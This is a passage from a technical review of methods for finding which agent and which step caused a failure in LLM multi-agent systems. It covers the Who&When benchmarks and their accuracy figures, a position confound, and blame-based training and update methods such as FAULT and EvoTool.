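| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Short logs have at most ten steps, and long ones up to 130. On the short logs, all three methods found the step at fault less often than random guessing would. Averaged over all conditions, including those in which the model had the solution, the best method for finding the agent at fault was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

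An engineer looking for a module to retrain mainly needs to know which agent failed, but a model can name the right agent for the wrong reason, so the 53.5% figure may overstate how useful its answers are. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a later test on the long logs in which GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. Retraining the right module on the wrong situations may not fix the fault.

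Zhang and colleagues had the model first identify the agent at fault from the whole log and then check only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per failure, compared with 88,000 for reading step by step and 17,000 for reading the whole log once.

Adding up the verdicts over many failures worked better. On the long logs, which all came from one system, the agent each method blamed most often was also the one the experts blamed most often. A team that can wait for a few dozen failures before retraining a module should therefore trust the totals more than any single diagnosis.

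### Later scores and failures with a known cause

Specialised methods have since overtaken these first attempts. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that AgenTracer, a model with 8 billion weights trained for this job, beat much larger general models on Who&When. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) was better at finding the faulty step than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them because it generates no text. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduced CHIEF, which uses a graph of the dependencies between steps to trace an error that surfaces late back to the step that introduced it.

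EMFA, the method of *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models how an error spreads from one step to the next. In a comparison from October 2026 that included CHIEF, it had the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark. Every method in that comparison was still markedly worse at finding the faulty step than at finding the faulty agent.

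Some of the progress may come from the benchmark itself. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* identifies the position of the labelled step as a confound. If 30% of the labels fell on the first step, a program that always answered "step 1" would score 30% without reading anything. The paper therefore counts only the improvement over guessing from position. StepFinder uses position in its scoring, so part of its lead could come from position alone.

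Who&When Pro deals with the missing ground truth by creating failures on purpose. As *ReCast* (2026) describes it, the benchmark's builders took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 runs in which that error turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known without asking an expert. But each run has only one inserted error and had otherwise gone well. A method could score highly and still fail on joint faults, such as those in both the planner and the controller, where repairing only one is not enough.

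Expecting a single correct answer for each failure may be a mistake. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some failures in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. Yet *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another recent benchmark, still requires one agent and one step per failure, so a method cannot report shared blame even when that is correct.

### Turning a diagnosis into a penalty

Training can make use of diagnoses that are too unreliable for a single repair. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, train a language-model agent that diagnoses its own attempts. Their method, FAULT, has three stages:

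1. **Diagnose.** After each attempt, the agent lists its errors, giving the type, the step and an exact quotation from that step. The program discards any error whose quotation does not match.
2. **Price.** The program compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. Types of error that are more common in failures get a higher price.
3. **Redistribute.** The attempt receives a total penalty $P$, and step $t$ gets the share $P\,h_t/\sum_r h_r$, where $h_t$ is the summed price of the errors at that step.

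If an attempt has an error with a weight of 1.0 at step 3 and another with a weight of 0.4 at step 7, step 3 gets 71% of the penalty, step 7 gets 29%, and the other steps get none. The total penalty is small enough that a successful attempt always scores higher than a failed one.

Zhu and colleagues had a separate language model mark the decisive step in 300 failed attempts at ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. FAULT put its heaviest penalty on exactly that step in 82 attempts, while GiGPO, which compares attempts that passed through the same state, did so in 21. FAULT still missed the marked step in most attempts, and the marks themselves are no more certain than the judgments of the language models in Who&When. Before training began, the agent's diagnoses located the main error to within two steps 48% of the time, short of the researchers' target of 60%.

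The trained agent nevertheless succeeded on 91.0% of 134 new household tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO from the same starting weights. One reason may be that a misplaced penalty does little harm when averaged over thousands of attempts. FAULT also learns from groups of attempts at the same task that all succeed or all fail, which made up around 60% of the groups. Ordinary training has nothing to compare in these groups, but FAULT can still tell the attempts apart by their errors. On question-answering tasks of at most four steps, where the outcome comes soon after every decision, it did slightly worse than GiGPO (43.8% against 46.5%).

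FAULT assigns blame to the steps of a single network, not to modules. In a modular agent, one could add up the penalties over the steps that each module controlled, but Zhu and colleagues did not test this. Faults that show up in a later module would still be a problem, because the penalties measure how strongly behavior is associated with failure. If a bad handoff makes the docking module bump into walls, bumping will be more common in failures, so it will get a high penalty that counts against the docking module.

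### Updates aimed by blame

EvoTool, by Shuo Yang and others (2026), assigns blame to decide which changes to make to an agent's tool-use policies, and keeps a diverse set of versions to choose from. Xu and colleagues adapted it to their portfolio task, where its average Sharpe ratio of 1.37 was the best of the earlier self-improving methods. However, the standard deviation over five seeds was 1.74, and a simple rule that buys recently rising shares scored 1.44. The comparison didn't include a version of EvoTool that changed its policies at random, so it doesn't show whether assigning blame helped.

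Xu and colleagues' own agent also uses diagnosis, but less often. Periodically, a language model reads the results of many episodes, explains why performance fell, and may propose a new way of retrieving memories. After losses in a falling market, for example, it concluded that memories from rising markets were misleading and wrote a filter to exclude them. The average reward for the group of retrieval policies rose from 0.19 to 0.38 in the next period.

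On the portfolio task, adding this diagnosis raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.68 to 2.13, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.38$). The evidence was stronger on a stream of support tickets, where the agent sent each ticket to one of eight destinations and the type of ticket changed over time. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 84.0% over five seeds. However, the improvement came from adding a part that the agent lacked, and the researchers had designed the last phase of the stream so that none of the original retrieval methods could handle it. The diagnosis made no difference on newsgroup posts, where one retrieval method was best throughout.
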